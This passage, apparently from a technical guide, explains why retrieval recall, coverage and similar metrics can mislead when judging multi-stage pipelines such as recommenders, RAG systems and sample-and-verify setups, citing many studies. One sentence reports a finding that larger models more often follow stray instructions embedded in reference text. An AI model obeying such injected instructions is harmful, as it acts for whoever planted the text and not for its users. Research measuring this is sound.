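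*A Multi-Source Ensemble Approach to Candidate Generation* (Zaidi, Rincon and Hassantabar, 2026) describes a holiday-rental recommender at the travel company Expedia with several such filters. Fixed rules drop listings that have too few open dates, are too far from the destination, have poor ratings or hold the wrong number of guests. A gain in the number of suitable listings measured before those rules apply might consist largely of listings that the customer would never see.

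A later stage can lose many correct candidates even when it is more elaborate than the earlier one. *When Rerankers Work Together* (Chen, Hou and Rui, 2026) used NoLiMa, a test that hides the evidence for a question in a long book text and words it differently from the question. In 870 test cases, each method could keep at most 30% of the text for the reader, the language model Gemma 3.

| Method of selecting text | Evidence kept | Right answers |
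|---|---|---|
| CrossEncoder alone | 50.7% | 21.5% |
| Cache-Pointwise, then CrossEncoder | 72.5% | 28.5% |
| Cache-Pointwise alone | 86.1% | 31.5% |

Cache-Pointwise is a fast scorer that compares stored summaries of sentences with the question. The CrossEncoder is slower and processes the question and each sentence together. Adding Cache-Pointwise to a system that already had the CrossEncoder raised accuracy by seven points, and then removing the CrossEncoder would have raised it by another three. A team that ran only the first comparison would keep both scorers and miss the second gain.

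### Duplicates and merged lists

Suppose the first five search results are copies of one page, the sixth is a different page and the seventh is the right one. Deduplication removes the four surplus copies, which moves the right page from rank 7 to rank 3. Top-5 accuracy therefore records a miss if measured before deduplication but a hit if measured after. If a new search returns only one copy, accuracy measured before deduplication improves, even though the reader sees the same top three pages. Measuring before deduplication thus makes repetitive lists look worse than they are and exaggerates the gain from making them less repetitive.

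The gain is real, though, if copies take up limited space. If a search passes on only ten results and four are surplus copies, the reader gets six distinct pages. Removing the copies earlier would make room for four more pages, and one of those might be the only page with the right answer.

Pipelines that merge lists from several sources can lose correct candidates. A common method, reciprocal rank fusion, gives an item 1/(60 + r) points for rank r in each list and adds up the points. Suppose a good source and a poor source each supply 30 items, with no overlap, and the merged list keeps 30. With equal weights, it keeps the top 15 from each and drops every correct item ranked 16 to 30 in the good list. *Decision4Rec* (2026) measured such losses in four product domains and found that equal-weight fusion lost 4–29% of the correct items that the main recommender had found. Even tuned weights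 lost some in three of the four domains. The merged pool could easily have scored higher on a measure of variety, because it draws on more sources.

The rule for scoring duplicates also matters. ConRetroBert keeps only the best score, so a prediction produced by ten templates scores no higher than if only the best-scoring template had produced it. Adding the scores instead would work like voting, with each template that produces a prediction contributing to its total.

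### Several right candidates but one label

When several candidates lead to the correct output, a metric that credits only the labelled one can move in the opposite direction from accuracy. Suppose that, on 100 inputs, a system ranks the labelled candidate first 40 times and an equally good unlabelled one first 20 times. In a new version, these counts are 38 and 25. The label-based metric falls from 40% to 38%, while accuracy rises from 60% to 63%. If the versions were reversed, someone relying on this metric would replace the better system with the worse one.

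The metric always understates accuracy in such a case. No fixed correction works for ConRetroBert, because the unlabelled share varies greatly between types of reaction. Checking the output that each candidate produces, as yield coverage does, avoids the problem wherever running the candidates takes little compute.

### The other candidates in the pool

Selection accuracy, s, depends on how many wrong candidates are in the pool and how often the selector prefers each one to the right candidate. Suppose a selector prefers the right candidate to any given wrong one 95% of the time, independently, and picks the right one only if it prefers it in every comparison. With five wrong candidates s is 0.95⁵, or 0.77, and with ten it is 0.60. If going from five to ten raises coverage from 0.80 to 0.90, accuracy (coverage times s) still falls from 0.62 to 0.54. Coverage cannot fall as a pool grows, so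 it exaggerates the benefit of a larger pool whenever the selector is likely to mistake the extra candidates for the right one. The number of wrong candidates alone doesn't determine s, because one that the selector prefers to the right candidate 40% of the time lowers s more than ten that are each preferred 1% of the time.

Chen and colleagues measured this effect with Gemma 3, which answered 22.2% of the questions correctly when given the full book text, about 32,000 tokens long, and 95.1% when given only the evidence. Coverage was 100% both times, so the entire difference comes from s. Cache-Pointwise removed the evidence in 14% of cases, so a team choosing by coverage would have kept the full text instead. Yet Cache-Pointwise raised accuracy to 31.5%, because it also removed more than two thirds of the other text. Provence, a method that scores sentences in context, lost the evidence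 in half the cases and did about as well as the full text (22.3%).

The harm also depends on which model does the selecting. Adding Provence after Cache-Pointwise barely changed Gemma 3's accuracy, from 31.5% to 31.7%, but lowered Llama 3.1's from 26.6% to 21.8%, even though both readers received identical text. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Retrieval Bottlenecks in LLM-Based Cold-Start Recommendation* (2026) held a pool of 200 candidates fixed and changed the ranker. A small trained model improved on the pool's original order by 1.3–2.7 percentage points in all five domains, whereas prompting a language model to rerank the pool often made the order worse. When the language model reranked another retriever's candidates for 1,000 Yelp users, it moved the right item out of the top ten for 37 users and into it for only 6.

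### A later stage tuned to the old candidates

A selector trained on one stage's output may handle a new stage's output badly. Suppose a rental site's ranker was trained on listings with many past viewers. Of 1,000 customers, 800 have a suitable listing in the candidate pool, and 600 of them (75%) get one as their first recommendation. A new candidate generator finds suitable listings for 80 more customers, all of them new listings with few viewers, and the ranker puts a suitable listing first for only 8 of these customers. Accuracy rises by 0.8 points, rather than the 6 points expected if the ranker had still succeeded 75% of the time. After retraining, the ranker might succeed for 50 of the 80, so an end-to-end test run before retraining would underrate the new generator.

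Much of the evidence on this comes from two-stage recommenders, which face the problem whenever someone updates one stage. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2021), in *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems*, divide a system's *regret*, the reward that it misses by not recommending the best item, into two parts:

regret = (best item overall − best candidate) + (best candidate − item chosen).

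The candidate generators account for the first part and the ranker for the second. In simulations with Amazon product data, the first part dominated with few generators and the second with many. Pool size alone explains much of this. About 10% of the items were correct, so ten generators each picking one item at random from separate parts of the catalogue would include a correct one about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

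Hron and colleagues also prove that training each generator separately can leave a permanent loss, even with unlimited data. Their simplest example has three items with average rewards of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. One generator can propose only the first item, and the other must choose between the second and third. The second generator is a linear model with too few features, which represent the first item as the exact negative of the third. If it trains on all three items, its predictions for the first and third must be opposite numbers, and the best fit is −0.375 and 0.375. It predicts 0.5 for the second item, so it proposes that one, and the ranker never receives the best item. If it trains only on the two items it can propose, it predicts both rewards correctly.

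Training each generator only on its own items isn't a general solution, because Hron and colleagues construct another case where that fails and training on everything works. They chose these cases to be unfavourable, so the proof establishes that separate training can fail but not how often it does. They are more optimistic about rankers, which can do well with separate training if they keep learning from the candidates they receive. A ranker that isn't retrained has no such guarantee. Their earlier paper, *Exploration in two-stage recommender systems* (2020), shows that a method of trying out uncertain items can be nearly optimal in a one-stage system yet keep losing reward indefinitely in a two-stage one.

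Later work supports the concern about fixed rankers. *Cooperative Retriever and Ranker in Deep Recommenders* (2022) points out that changing only the number of candidates the first stage passes on gives the ranker a different mix of items from the one it trained on. *Towards Two-Stage Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2025) compared several ways of training on logged data, with pools of 500, 1,000 and 1,500 candidates. A ranker trained in advance on the old generator's candidates did worst, and training both stages together did best. Both stages used the same simple kind of model, so the result may not carry over to systems with a much more powerful ranker.

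*Learning Cascade Ranking as One Network* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives figures that fit the formula directly. It uses RecFlow, a dataset from the short-video platform Kuaishou. For each request, a retrieval model kept 30 of 40 videos, and a ranking model kept 20 of those 30. Ten of the original 40 were correct. The third column below is the last column divided by the second.

| Training method | Right videos kept by retrieval | Share of those kept by ranking | Right videos kept by both |
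|---|---|---|---|
| Each model separately | 97.1% | 88.0% | 85.4% |
| RankFlow | 96.6% | 89.6% | 86.5% |
| LCRON | 97.0% | 90.0% | 87.3% |

RankFlow trains the ranking model on what the retrieval model passes on, then uses the ranking model's predictions to improve retrieval. LCRON, the paper's own method, trains both models to raise the chance that a correct video passes both steps. Training the two models separately gave the best retrieval of the eight methods compared, but only the sixth-best final result.

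Better cooperation may explain only part of that. The separately trained ranking model was also a weaker ranker: when tested on all 40 videos without retrieval, it kept 84.1% of the right ones, compared with 87.3% for LCRON's ranking model. Adding retrieval raised the separately trained model's figure to 85.4%, presumably by removing some wrong videos that it would have ranked too high. LCRON's ranking model gained almost nothing from retrieval.

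Zaidi and colleagues had the same problem at Expedia. Adding a second source of candidates raised recall in the first 300 by 14.8% and improved the final ranking of the listings that people booked. But the ranker's training depends on the candidates it receives, so they couldn't say how much of the improvement came from the candidates themselves. Comparing a ranker retrained for the new pool with an old ranker on the old pool would mix the effect of the new candidates with the effect of retraining. Training a new ranker for each pool gives a fairer comparison.

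A gain can also disappear because the ranker is weak rather than badly matched. When Wang added text search to a recommender for beauty products, recall rose but the final ranking didn't improve. The rerankers, including ones trained for the task, achieved less than 16% of the highest score possible with their candidates, so they were probably too weak to use the better pool.

### Recording the losses in a pipeline

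To find out which mechanisms are at work in a particular pipeline, start by writing down what each metric counts, what it divides by and where in the pipeline it applies. For the help desk, the list would look like this:

| Metric | Unit | Denominator | Point of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-10 accuracy | Questions whose labelled document appears | All 100 questions | Search results |
| Recall@10 | Relevant documents found | All relevant documents for a question, then averaged over questions | Search results |
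| Coverage | Questions with a right document | All 100 questions | Documents that the reader receives |
| Selection accuracy | Questions where the reader relies on a right document | The 80 questions with one in the pool | Reader's choice |
| End-task accuracy | Right answers | All 100 questions | Final answer |

Two metrics that differ in any column can move in opposite directions even when both are correct. The last column needs particular care if a stage reads only part of its input. Wang's language models sometimes received fewer than the 100 retrieved candidates because of input length limits, and a reranker that reads only the top 30 candidates cannot select a correct item at rank 60.

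Then follow the right candidates through the pipeline:

1. Run the old and new versions on the same inputs and save the identity and rank of every candidate after each step.
2. Judge candidates by the output they lead to, and mark every right one, labelled or not.
3. After each step, count the inputs that still have a right candidate.
4. Count the outputs that are right without one, so that they don't inflate selection accuracy.

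Suppose the engineers do this for the help desk and a new search component.

| Questions out of 100 | Old search | New search |
|---|---|---|
| Right document after search | 86 | 90 |
| After filter | 80 | 81 |
| After deduplication | 80 | 81 |
| Reader relies on a right document | 68 | 66 |
| Right from memory | 3 | 3 |
| Right answer | 71 | 69 |

The search found a right document for four more questions. The filter removed the last right document for nine questions instead of six, and the reader chose wrongly on fifteen instead of twelve. It would be premature to work further on the search before reading those 24 questions, which would show whether the filter is too strict for the new documents and which wrong documents the reader chooses.

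Gains in some cases can hide losses in others when only totals are compared, so the engineers need the stored candidates as well as the counts. On NoLiMa questions that require world knowledge, putting Cache-Pointwise before Provence kept the evidence in 237 of the 362 cases where Provence alone had lost it, but lost it in about 59 of the 268 where Provence alone had kept it. Most public datasets don't allow this check because they record only what the user finally saw. According to *UniRec* (2026), the RecFlow dataset also records the candidates that each stage removed, so researchers can reconstruct the pool at every step.

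## Checking a retrieval gain against the answers it produces

The help desk is an example of *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a language model answers questions using text that a search system finds for it. A typical RAG system works in four steps:

1. It retrieves perhaps a hundred passages from a large collection. Keyword search, usually with a formula called BM25, favours passages that share rare words with the question. Vector search represents the question and each passage as lists of numbers and returns the passages closest to the question.
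2. A slower model reranks those passages by reading each one together with the question.
3. The system packs the best ones into the *context*, the text that the reader receives. The context has a limit measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so packing often means cutting or compressing passages.
4. The reader writes an answer from the context.

Developers usually compute recall after the first or second step. A gain there may not improve the answers, because packing can drop the new evidence or the search can also return related but useless passages that mislead the reader.

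### Whether the answer survives packing

Suppose the search finds the shop's returns policy, but only 120 words fit in the context. The system keeps the policy's opening paragraph and drops the sentence that gives laptop buyers 30 days. Recall is perfect, but the reader can't answer the question. For such cases, Bala proposes a measure called *answer-in-context*, which is 1 if a correct answer appears word for word in the text placed in the context, ignoring formatting, and 0 otherwise.

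Bala's main experiment used 500 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several documents. The context held at most 160 tokens, and the reader was Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from 2024. Bala scored the answers by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that are in the reference answer) and recall (the share of the reference's words that are in the answer). If the reference is "Marie Curie", the answer "physicist Marie Curie" has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.8.

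Across these questions and five packing methods, F1 correlated at 0.50 with answer-in-context but only at 0.31 with recall@5. Recall@5 alone explained 8.5% of the variance in F1, and adding answer-in-context raised this to 25.7%. When the search had found every needed document, F1 averaged 0.61 if the answer was still in the context after packing and 0.20 in the 27% of cases where it wasn't.

Answer-in-context measures coverage at the reader's input, the C in A = C · s, and does not measure s. It is related to correctness because the right answer in these datasets is usually a phrase from a document, so a reader that never sees the phrase will usually fail. But even when the search found everything and the answer survived packing, the reader gave exactly the right answer only half the time. Bala argues that the measure adds information to recall because the two correlate at only 0.41, but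 this does not show that it differs from correctness. Answer-in-context can also be 1 when the text doesn't support the answer. If the answer is "1998", any sentence containing that year will count.

A metric can also correlate with answer quality across questions without showing which system is better. Brabant (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, illustrates this with an imaginary metric that measures only how easy each question is. It would correlate with answer quality, because easy questions get better answers, but it would give every system the same score. Bala also compared packing methods on the same questions, which avoids this problem.

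On 2WikiMultiHopQA, another set of questions that need several documents, Bala compared a new packer with a hand-tuned rule. The packer looks for passages that complement each other, while the rule favours passages containing question words not yet covered. The packer raised the share of needed documents that reached the reader by 5.4 percentage points, but answer-in-context fell by 0.7 points and F1 by 0.008, which is well within chance. The document that the rule ranked first usually contained the answer already, so the extra documents supplied only linking facts.

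On HotpotQA, a compression program that deletes individual words lowered answer-in-context by 24 points and F1 by 0.125 compared with the packer. This fits Bala's account, although text with missing words may also be harder to read.

Bala's results for a larger reader, Qwen2.5-14B, show how the two measures can rank packing methods differently on HotpotQA:

| Packing method | Needed documents reaching the reader | Answer-in-context | Answer F1 |
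|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant passages until the context is full | 68.5% | 58.3% | 0.386 |
| Same, avoiding similar passages | 68.0% | 59.7% | 0.413 |
| Bala's packer | 77.8% | 63.4% | 0.431 |
| Hand-tuned rule | 74.0% | 63.8% | 0.460 |

Answer-in-context ranks the four methods in the same order as F1, whereas document coverage ranks Bala's packer first. But the packer and the rule differ by only 0.4 points on answer-in-context, too little to explain the difference in F1. With the 3B reader, the packer beat the rule by 0.022. The packed texts don't depend on the reader, so no measure computed from the text alone could have predicted both results. Chance may explain part of this, since only these two of Bala's 14 comparisons between the two methods were statistically significant.

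Answer-in-context also requires a short answer. For long answers, Bala uses a graded version that finds the stretch of context containing the largest share of the answer's words. On ExpertQA, whose answers never appear word for word, this version has a correlation of 0.32 with F1.

The unit a metric counts can matter as much as the pipeline stage it measures. Brabant studied a question-answering system at the telecoms company Orange that uses GPT-3.5 to answer from five extracts of business documents. Two evaluators scored its answers to 96 questions. Their scores correlated at 0.05 with recall counted in documents and at 0.35 with recall counted in words of the evidence. Orange's documents average about 1,100 words, so the search can return an extract from the right document that doesn't include the sentence needed to answer the question.

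### Passages that mislead the reader

Suppose two searches for the return period for laptops each retrieve five passages, and in both, only the top passage gives the answer. The other four are about gift cards in the first search, and give the return periods for phones, tablets, headphones and televisions in the second. Standard ranking metrics score the two searches equally, because each has one relevant passage in the same position, but the second set of passages makes a wrong answer much more likely.

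Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*. They told the reader models to decline if the context didn't contain the answer, and defined the *distracting effect* of an irrelevant passage as the probability that a reader given only that passage answers instead of declining. Using questions from Natural Questions, they combined one relevant passage with either four weak distractors (distracting effect below 0.2) or four hard ones (above 0.8).

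| Reader | Right answers with weak distractors | Right answers with hard distractors | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.1% | 75.6% | 5.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 82.2% | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.3% | 83.5% | 6.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 84.0% | 78.9% | 5.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 88.3% | 82.0% | 6.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87.8% | 78.7% | 9.1 |

To include this effect in a metric, Trappolini and colleagues give each passage p a *utility* for a question q:

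u(q, p) = R(q, p) · (1 − P(no response | q, p)).

R is 1 if the passage contains the answer and −1 if it doesn't. A relevant passage thus has a high utility if the reader is likely to answer from it, and an irrelevant one has a strongly negative utility if it tempts the reader to answer. Their metric, UDCG (utility and distraction-aware cumulative gain), combines the utilities of the k passages in the context:

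UDCG = σ( (1/k) Σ u⁺ + (γ/k) Σ u⁻ ).

Here u⁺ stands for the positive utilities and u⁻ for the negative ones. The weight γ is 1/3, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) keeps the result between 0 and 1.

Suppose the reader would answer from the right laptop passage 90% of the time, from each gift-card passage 10% of the time, and from each passage about another product 90% of the time. The sum inside σ is 0.9/5 − (1/3)(0.4/5) = 0.153 for the first search and 0.9/5 − (1/3)(3.6/5) = −0.06 for the second. UDCG is therefore 0.538 for the first search and 0.485 for the second, while precision is 0.2 for both. These scores don't estimate accuracy and are useful only for ranking contexts.

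Trappolini and colleagues tested UDCG with the same six readers on five datasets, one of them biomedical. For each question, they built ten contexts of five passages each and checked whether each metric ranked contexts that led to right answers highest, those where the reader declined to answer next, and those that led to wrong answers lowest. They compared contexts only within the same question, so easy questions can't inflate the result. Averaged over all 30 combinations of reader and dataset, the rank correlation was 0.64 for UDCG and 0.54 for nDCG, a standard metric that gives relevant passages more credit the higher they rank.

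The penalty for distractors explains only part of this gain. On Natural Questions, the average correlation was 0.52 for nDCG and 0.55 for precision, which ignores the order of the passages. Grading the relevant passages by how readily the reader uses them raised the correlation to 0.58, and penalising distractors raised it further to 0.61.

Choosing passages by utility reduced wrong answers more than it increased right ones. Trappolini and colleagues took the 25 passages that a search returned for each question and picked the best five, either by relevance labels alone or by utility. Both methods ranked every relevant passage above every irrelevant one. With Llama 3.3 70B, choosing by utility raised right answers from 78.4% to 80.2% and cut wrong ones from 9.5% to 3.0%, because the model declined to answer more often. Fewer wrong answers would be valuable to a shop that has to honour whatever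 its help desk promises.

UDCG requires the reader's token probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide, and the utilities have to be recomputed for every new reader. All the tests used English questions with short, checkable answers.

*DotRAG* (Moore, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where the search with higher recall led to worse answers. The DotRAG method searches by following chains of links through a knowledge graph, which is a network of linked facts such as actors and their films. Moore and colleagues compared it with plain vector search, giving both the same 10,000-token budget and the same reader, GPT-4o mini. Questions often had several right answers, so the researchers measured the share of right answers that the search found (retrieval recall) and the share that the reader then listed (answer recall).

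| Questions | Retrieval recall, vector search | Retrieval recall, DotRAG | Answer recall, vector search | Answer recall, DotRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, one link | 99.0% | 97.6% | 67.1% | 86.1% |
| Research papers, one link | 93.5% | 89.3% | 63.9% | 71.7% |
| Biomedicine, one link | 78.3% | 56.7% | 37.4% | 39.8% |
| Biomedicine, two links | 54.2% | 48.5% | 27.0% | 37.6% |

In the other three settings, DotRAG was ahead on both measures. Moore and colleagues suggest that irrelevant text around the right answers hindered the reader, and vector search did return more of it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a third method, LightRAG, had higher answer recall than vector search on the one-link film questions (74.9%), despite lower retrieval recall and a larger share of irrelevant material. The methods also present facts to the reader in different forms, which may explain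 some of the difference.

### Whether stronger readers resist distractors

*Practical RAG Evaluation* (Dallaire, 2025) hypothesises that if better readers ignore misleading passages, a metric that penalises those passages will become less accurate as readers improve. It recommends scoring how much of the best available evidence reaches the context, regardless of order. For teams whose readers are easily misled, it recommends reporting the share of poor passages separately.

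Strong 2025 models can still lose much of their accuracy when misleading text is added to their context. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added distracting text to 11 benchmarks. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.3% without distractors, 85.0% with a random document and 37.4% with a hard distractor. The open model gpt-oss-120b fell less, from 85.0% without distractors to 64.3% with a hard one. A team that compared the two models only without distractors would have chosen Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did much worse with misleading text.

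These drops probably overstate the problem for an ordinary search. A language model wrote each hard distractor for a specific question, and such text may be more misleading than anything in a real collection. The effect also varied a lot. Gemini lost only 1.6 points on SealQA, another question-answering benchmark.

In *Worse than Zero-shot?*, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used real text instead. They collected 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates, with verdicts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and searched Reddit for posts about each claim. All eight models they tested, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and o4-mini, judged claims less accurately when given potentially misleading posts than when given no posts. Only 36% of the claims had a post that helped a model reach the right verdict, so the collection was unusually poor. A shop's own policies should mislead a reader less often,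 except where old versions remain online.

Results for newer models are mixed and come from different tasks. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) hid four-step logic problems among up to 128 irrelevant rules. Qwen3.5-9B still solved every problem with 128 of them, while the smaller Gemma-4-E2B solved 80%. But an irrelevant rule is easier to dismiss than a passage that gives a plausible wrong answer. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tested stray instructions inside reference text and found that larger models were more likely to follow them, so larger models may handle some distractions better and others worse.

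Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini are well behind the best models of late 2026, so their accuracy losses don't show how large the effect is now. A team can measure the effect on its own reader by running it with and without the distracting passages its search returns.

### When lower recall does little harm

Comparing a question with every passage in a large collection is slow, so most vector search is approximate. It skips most comparisons and misses some of the closest passages. Developers of these methods also report "recall", but they mean the share of the closest passages that the search returned, whether or not those passages are relevant.

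*ANN Search* (Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis, 2026) tested how much this kind of recall affects a reader model's answers. The experiment took the ten passages nearest to each question and replaced up to six of them with the next-nearest ones, which lowered recall from 1.0 to as low as 0.4. The reader, Llama 3.1 8B, gave almost equally good answers throughout. On three datasets with human-written reference answers, the average grade from a language model varied by less than 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

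This is probably because the replacements were nearly as close to the question as the passages they replaced. Dimitropoulos therefore recommends comparing distances instead of counting matches. The proposed score divides the distance of each returned passage by the distance of the exact neighbour at the same rank, averages these ratios and takes the inverse. It never fell below 0.93 in the RAG tests, even when recall was 0.4. In separate speed tests on 100 neighbours, reaching 0.95 on recall took, on average, 1.9 to 9.4 times as many distance calculations as reaching 0.95 on the distance-based score, depending on the search method.

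This result doesn't show that recall is unimportant in general. The experiment always substituted the next-best passages, whereas a real search might return much worse ones for a few difficult questions. The answer scores may also miss important errors, because measures of textual similarity can rate "30 days" and "14 days" as almost the same. A reader model that learned the answer in training will do well with any passages. Checking whether the answer remained in the context as recall fell would show whether the replacement passages supplied the same evidence or the model could answer without it.

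### When better retrieval improves the answers

Experiments with research agents, which search many times before answering a hard question, provide good evidence that retrieval gains can improve final answers. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) compared search methods on *BrowseComp-Plus*, a benchmark that gives such agents a fixed collection to search. Reranking consistently improved both the ranking and the final answers, while reducing the number of searches. The open model gpt-oss-20b answered 57.2% of questions correctly with BM25, the best result without reranking. Adding a reranker raised this to 68.9%, close to the 70.1% reported for an agent based on GPT-5.

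BM25's success with search agents would have been hard to predict from its recall on whole questions. When *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) used each full question as the search query, BM25 put only 1.2% of the evidence documents in its first five results, compared with 14.5% for the vector model Qwen3-Embed-8B. But agents write their own, shorter queries. With those queries, and with the documents split into passages, BM25 beat the neural search methods in most of the comparisons in *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*.

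The best search method also depends on the collection. *SAGE* (2026) found that BM25 consistently beat vector search on its collection of longer documents, whereas BrowseComp-Plus had reported the opposite ranking for its agents. One reason may be that the vector model in BrowseComp-Plus read only the first 4,096 tokens of each document, which works well if the answer comes early. *SAGE* also reports that the choice of search method mattered less for stronger agents, such as those based on GPT-5 and o3, than for weaker ones.

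Higher recall doesn't always lead to more correct answers, even when the search method is fixed. *AgentIR* (2026) reports four set-ups that all used BM25 on BrowseComp-Plus. The two with the highest recall, 46.8% and 46.0%, had the lowest accuracy, 34.0% and 33.3%. How the agents used the evidence must also have affected accuracy.

Samuel and colleagues studied retrieval for written reports, comparing metrics that count relevant documents with metrics that count the separate facts in those documents and give less credit for repeats. The fact-based metrics predicted much better how many of the required facts would appear in the finished report. A fifth document that repeats the first four may be relevant, but it adds no new facts to the report.

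### Scoring what the next stage receives

A better metric for any stage measures what it passes to the next one, given the inputs it will receive in practice. If the help desk's search sends 100 passages to a reranker, its engineers should measure the coverage of those 100 passages, using the queries the system actually sends. If the packer then reduces them to 500 words, they should check whether those 500 words contain all the evidence needed for an answer. Counting passages that suggest a wrong answer would also help if tests show that such passages cause the reader to answer incorrectly.

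Checking packed text for known answers doesn't require running the reader, so the engineers can compare dozens of packing methods with little compute. They still need to test the best few by generating final answers with the reader they plan to use, because different readers can do better or worse with the same text.

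## Checking a larger pool of candidates against the one that is chosen

A language model can give a different answer each time it is run on the same question. Many systems therefore sample several answers, then use a vote, a set of tests or another model to pick one. Sampling more answers never lowers coverage, which is the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the samples, but the answer that the system returns may not improve and can get worse.

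### How coverage grows with sampling

Developers usually report coverage for such systems as *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is right. For code, "right" usually means that the program passes the benchmark's tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave a way to estimate it. Drawing only k samples per problem gives a noisy figure, so they drew n = 200, counted the c right ones, and calculated how often a random k of the 200 would include one of them:

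pass@k = 1 − choose(n − c, k) / choose(n, k), averaged over problems.

Here choose(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n. If three of ten samples are right and k is 2, the estimate is 1 − 21/45, or 53%.

If each sample on a problem is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then coverage, the probability that at least one of N samples is correct, is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.05, coverage is 40% with 10 samples, 92% with 50 and 99% with 100.

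This formula applies to a single problem, and using a benchmark's average p overestimates coverage. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from MATH, a set of competition problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved the average problem 27% of the time, which would mean 96% coverage after ten samples if all problems were equally hard. Actual coverage was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

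A model from Chen, Tworek and colleagues wrote at least one correct program for 77.5% of problems when it had 100 attempts at each. When they chose only the program with the highest average log-probability per token, it was correct for 44.5% of problems, compared with 37.7% for a single sample. Choosing this way therefore gained 6.8 percentage points over a single sample, much less than the 39.8 points that always choosing a correct program when there was one would have gained.

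### What a vote converges to

Majority voting returns the most common answer in the pool, even if that answer makes up less than half of the samples. Suppose the right answer has probability 0.30, one wrong answer has probability 0.40, and the remaining 0.30 is spread over many rare answers.

| Samples | Coverage | Vote is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | about 35% |
| 100 | almost 100% | about 11% |
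| 1,000 | almost 100% | under 0.1% |

Voting helps slightly at first, because the rare answers stop winning. With more samples, the correct answer's share settles near 30% and the common wrong answer's share near 40%, so the wrong answer wins almost every time. If the two probabilities were swapped, the accuracy of voting would approach 100%.

Over a whole benchmark, the vote's accuracy therefore approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is right. Bay and Yearick prove this in *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) and call the limit the modal ceiling. They measured it on 500 MATH problems, with 256 answers to each from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model that gets about 27% right with one sample. Coverage rose to 88%, while the vote's accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples.

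The vote settled early because many samples gave the same answers. Bay and Yearick calculate an effective number of answers, 1/Σq², where q is the share of samples that give each answer. Two equally common answers count as 2, and a rare third answer adds little. The median over the 500 problems was about 13.

The right answer made up more than half of samples on only 20% of problems. When the vote succeeded, it was usually because the wrong answers differed from one another. The gap between voting and coverage also depends on the model and the task. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 97% by voting, close to its coverage of 100%.

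### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

A system can avoid the limits of voting if it has a verifier, but most verifiers make mistakes. Suppose a verifier accepts right candidates at rate a and wrong ones at rate f, and the system returns one of the accepted candidates at random. Each sample has probability p·a of being right and accepted, and probability (1 − p)·f of being wrong and accepted. The share of accepted candidates that are right is therefore

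p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·f).

With p = 0.05, a = 0.9 and f = 0.05, this is 0.045 / 0.0925, or 49%. The number of samples doesn't appear in the formula, because drawing more samples adds correct and incorrect accepted candidates in the same proportion. Iyengar shows that accuracy with N samples is this limit multiplied by the chance that the verifier accepts any candidate, which here is 1 − (1 − 0.0925)^N.

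| Samples | Coverage | Accuracy with this verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 30% |
| 50 | 92% | 48% |
| 100 | 99% | 49% |

Halving f would raise the limit to 65%, but raising a to 1 would raise it only to 51%. More sampling can make up for right candidates that the verifier rejects, but not for wrong ones that it accepts.

Rejecting correct candidates matters when there are few samples. Iyengar studied a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified with a language model as the verifier. With one attempt per issue, returning only patches that the verifier rated above 0.5 cut the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the system had no other patch to return when it rejected a correct one. The best threshold was lenient with two attempts and stricter with four or more.

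Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the limit for several models on short programming tasks. They accepted programs that passed a benchmark's original tests, then ran a much larger set of tests to find the faulty ones. The weaker models' accepted programs were faulty more often. For some models, even an accepted program was less likely to be right than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of sampling could have made them as accurate. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests.

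Iyengar reports an apparently opposite result. The original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B but 31% of those from GPT-4o. Both results can hold because a strong model writes few wrong programs. If tests accept every correct program and 30% of the wrong ones from a model that is right 90% of the time, 97% of the accepted programs are correct. If they accept every correct program and 1.5% of the wrong ones from a model that is right 10% of the time, 88% of the accepted programs are correct. A verifier's error rate on one model therefore doesn't carry over to another.

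More sampling can also do harm if a wrong answer is worse than none. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right one does good, returning an accepted candidate helps on average only when its probability of being right is above c/(1 + c). For c = 4 that is 80%, well above the 49% in the example. Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often below ten, and sometimes zero, even if sampling took no compute. Problems that take many attempts to yield an accepted program tend to be hard, so the programs accepted late are more often wrong.

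Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, varied the verifier while keeping the candidates fixed. OLMo-2, a model with one billion parameters, answered 512 GSM8K questions 32 times each. Hou then selected from these answers with a perfect verifier, with versions of it that made random errors, and with a verifier that checked only the answer's format. The last column below divides accuracy by coverage, which was 0.772.

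| Selection method | Accuracy | Selection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect verifier | 0.772 | 100% |
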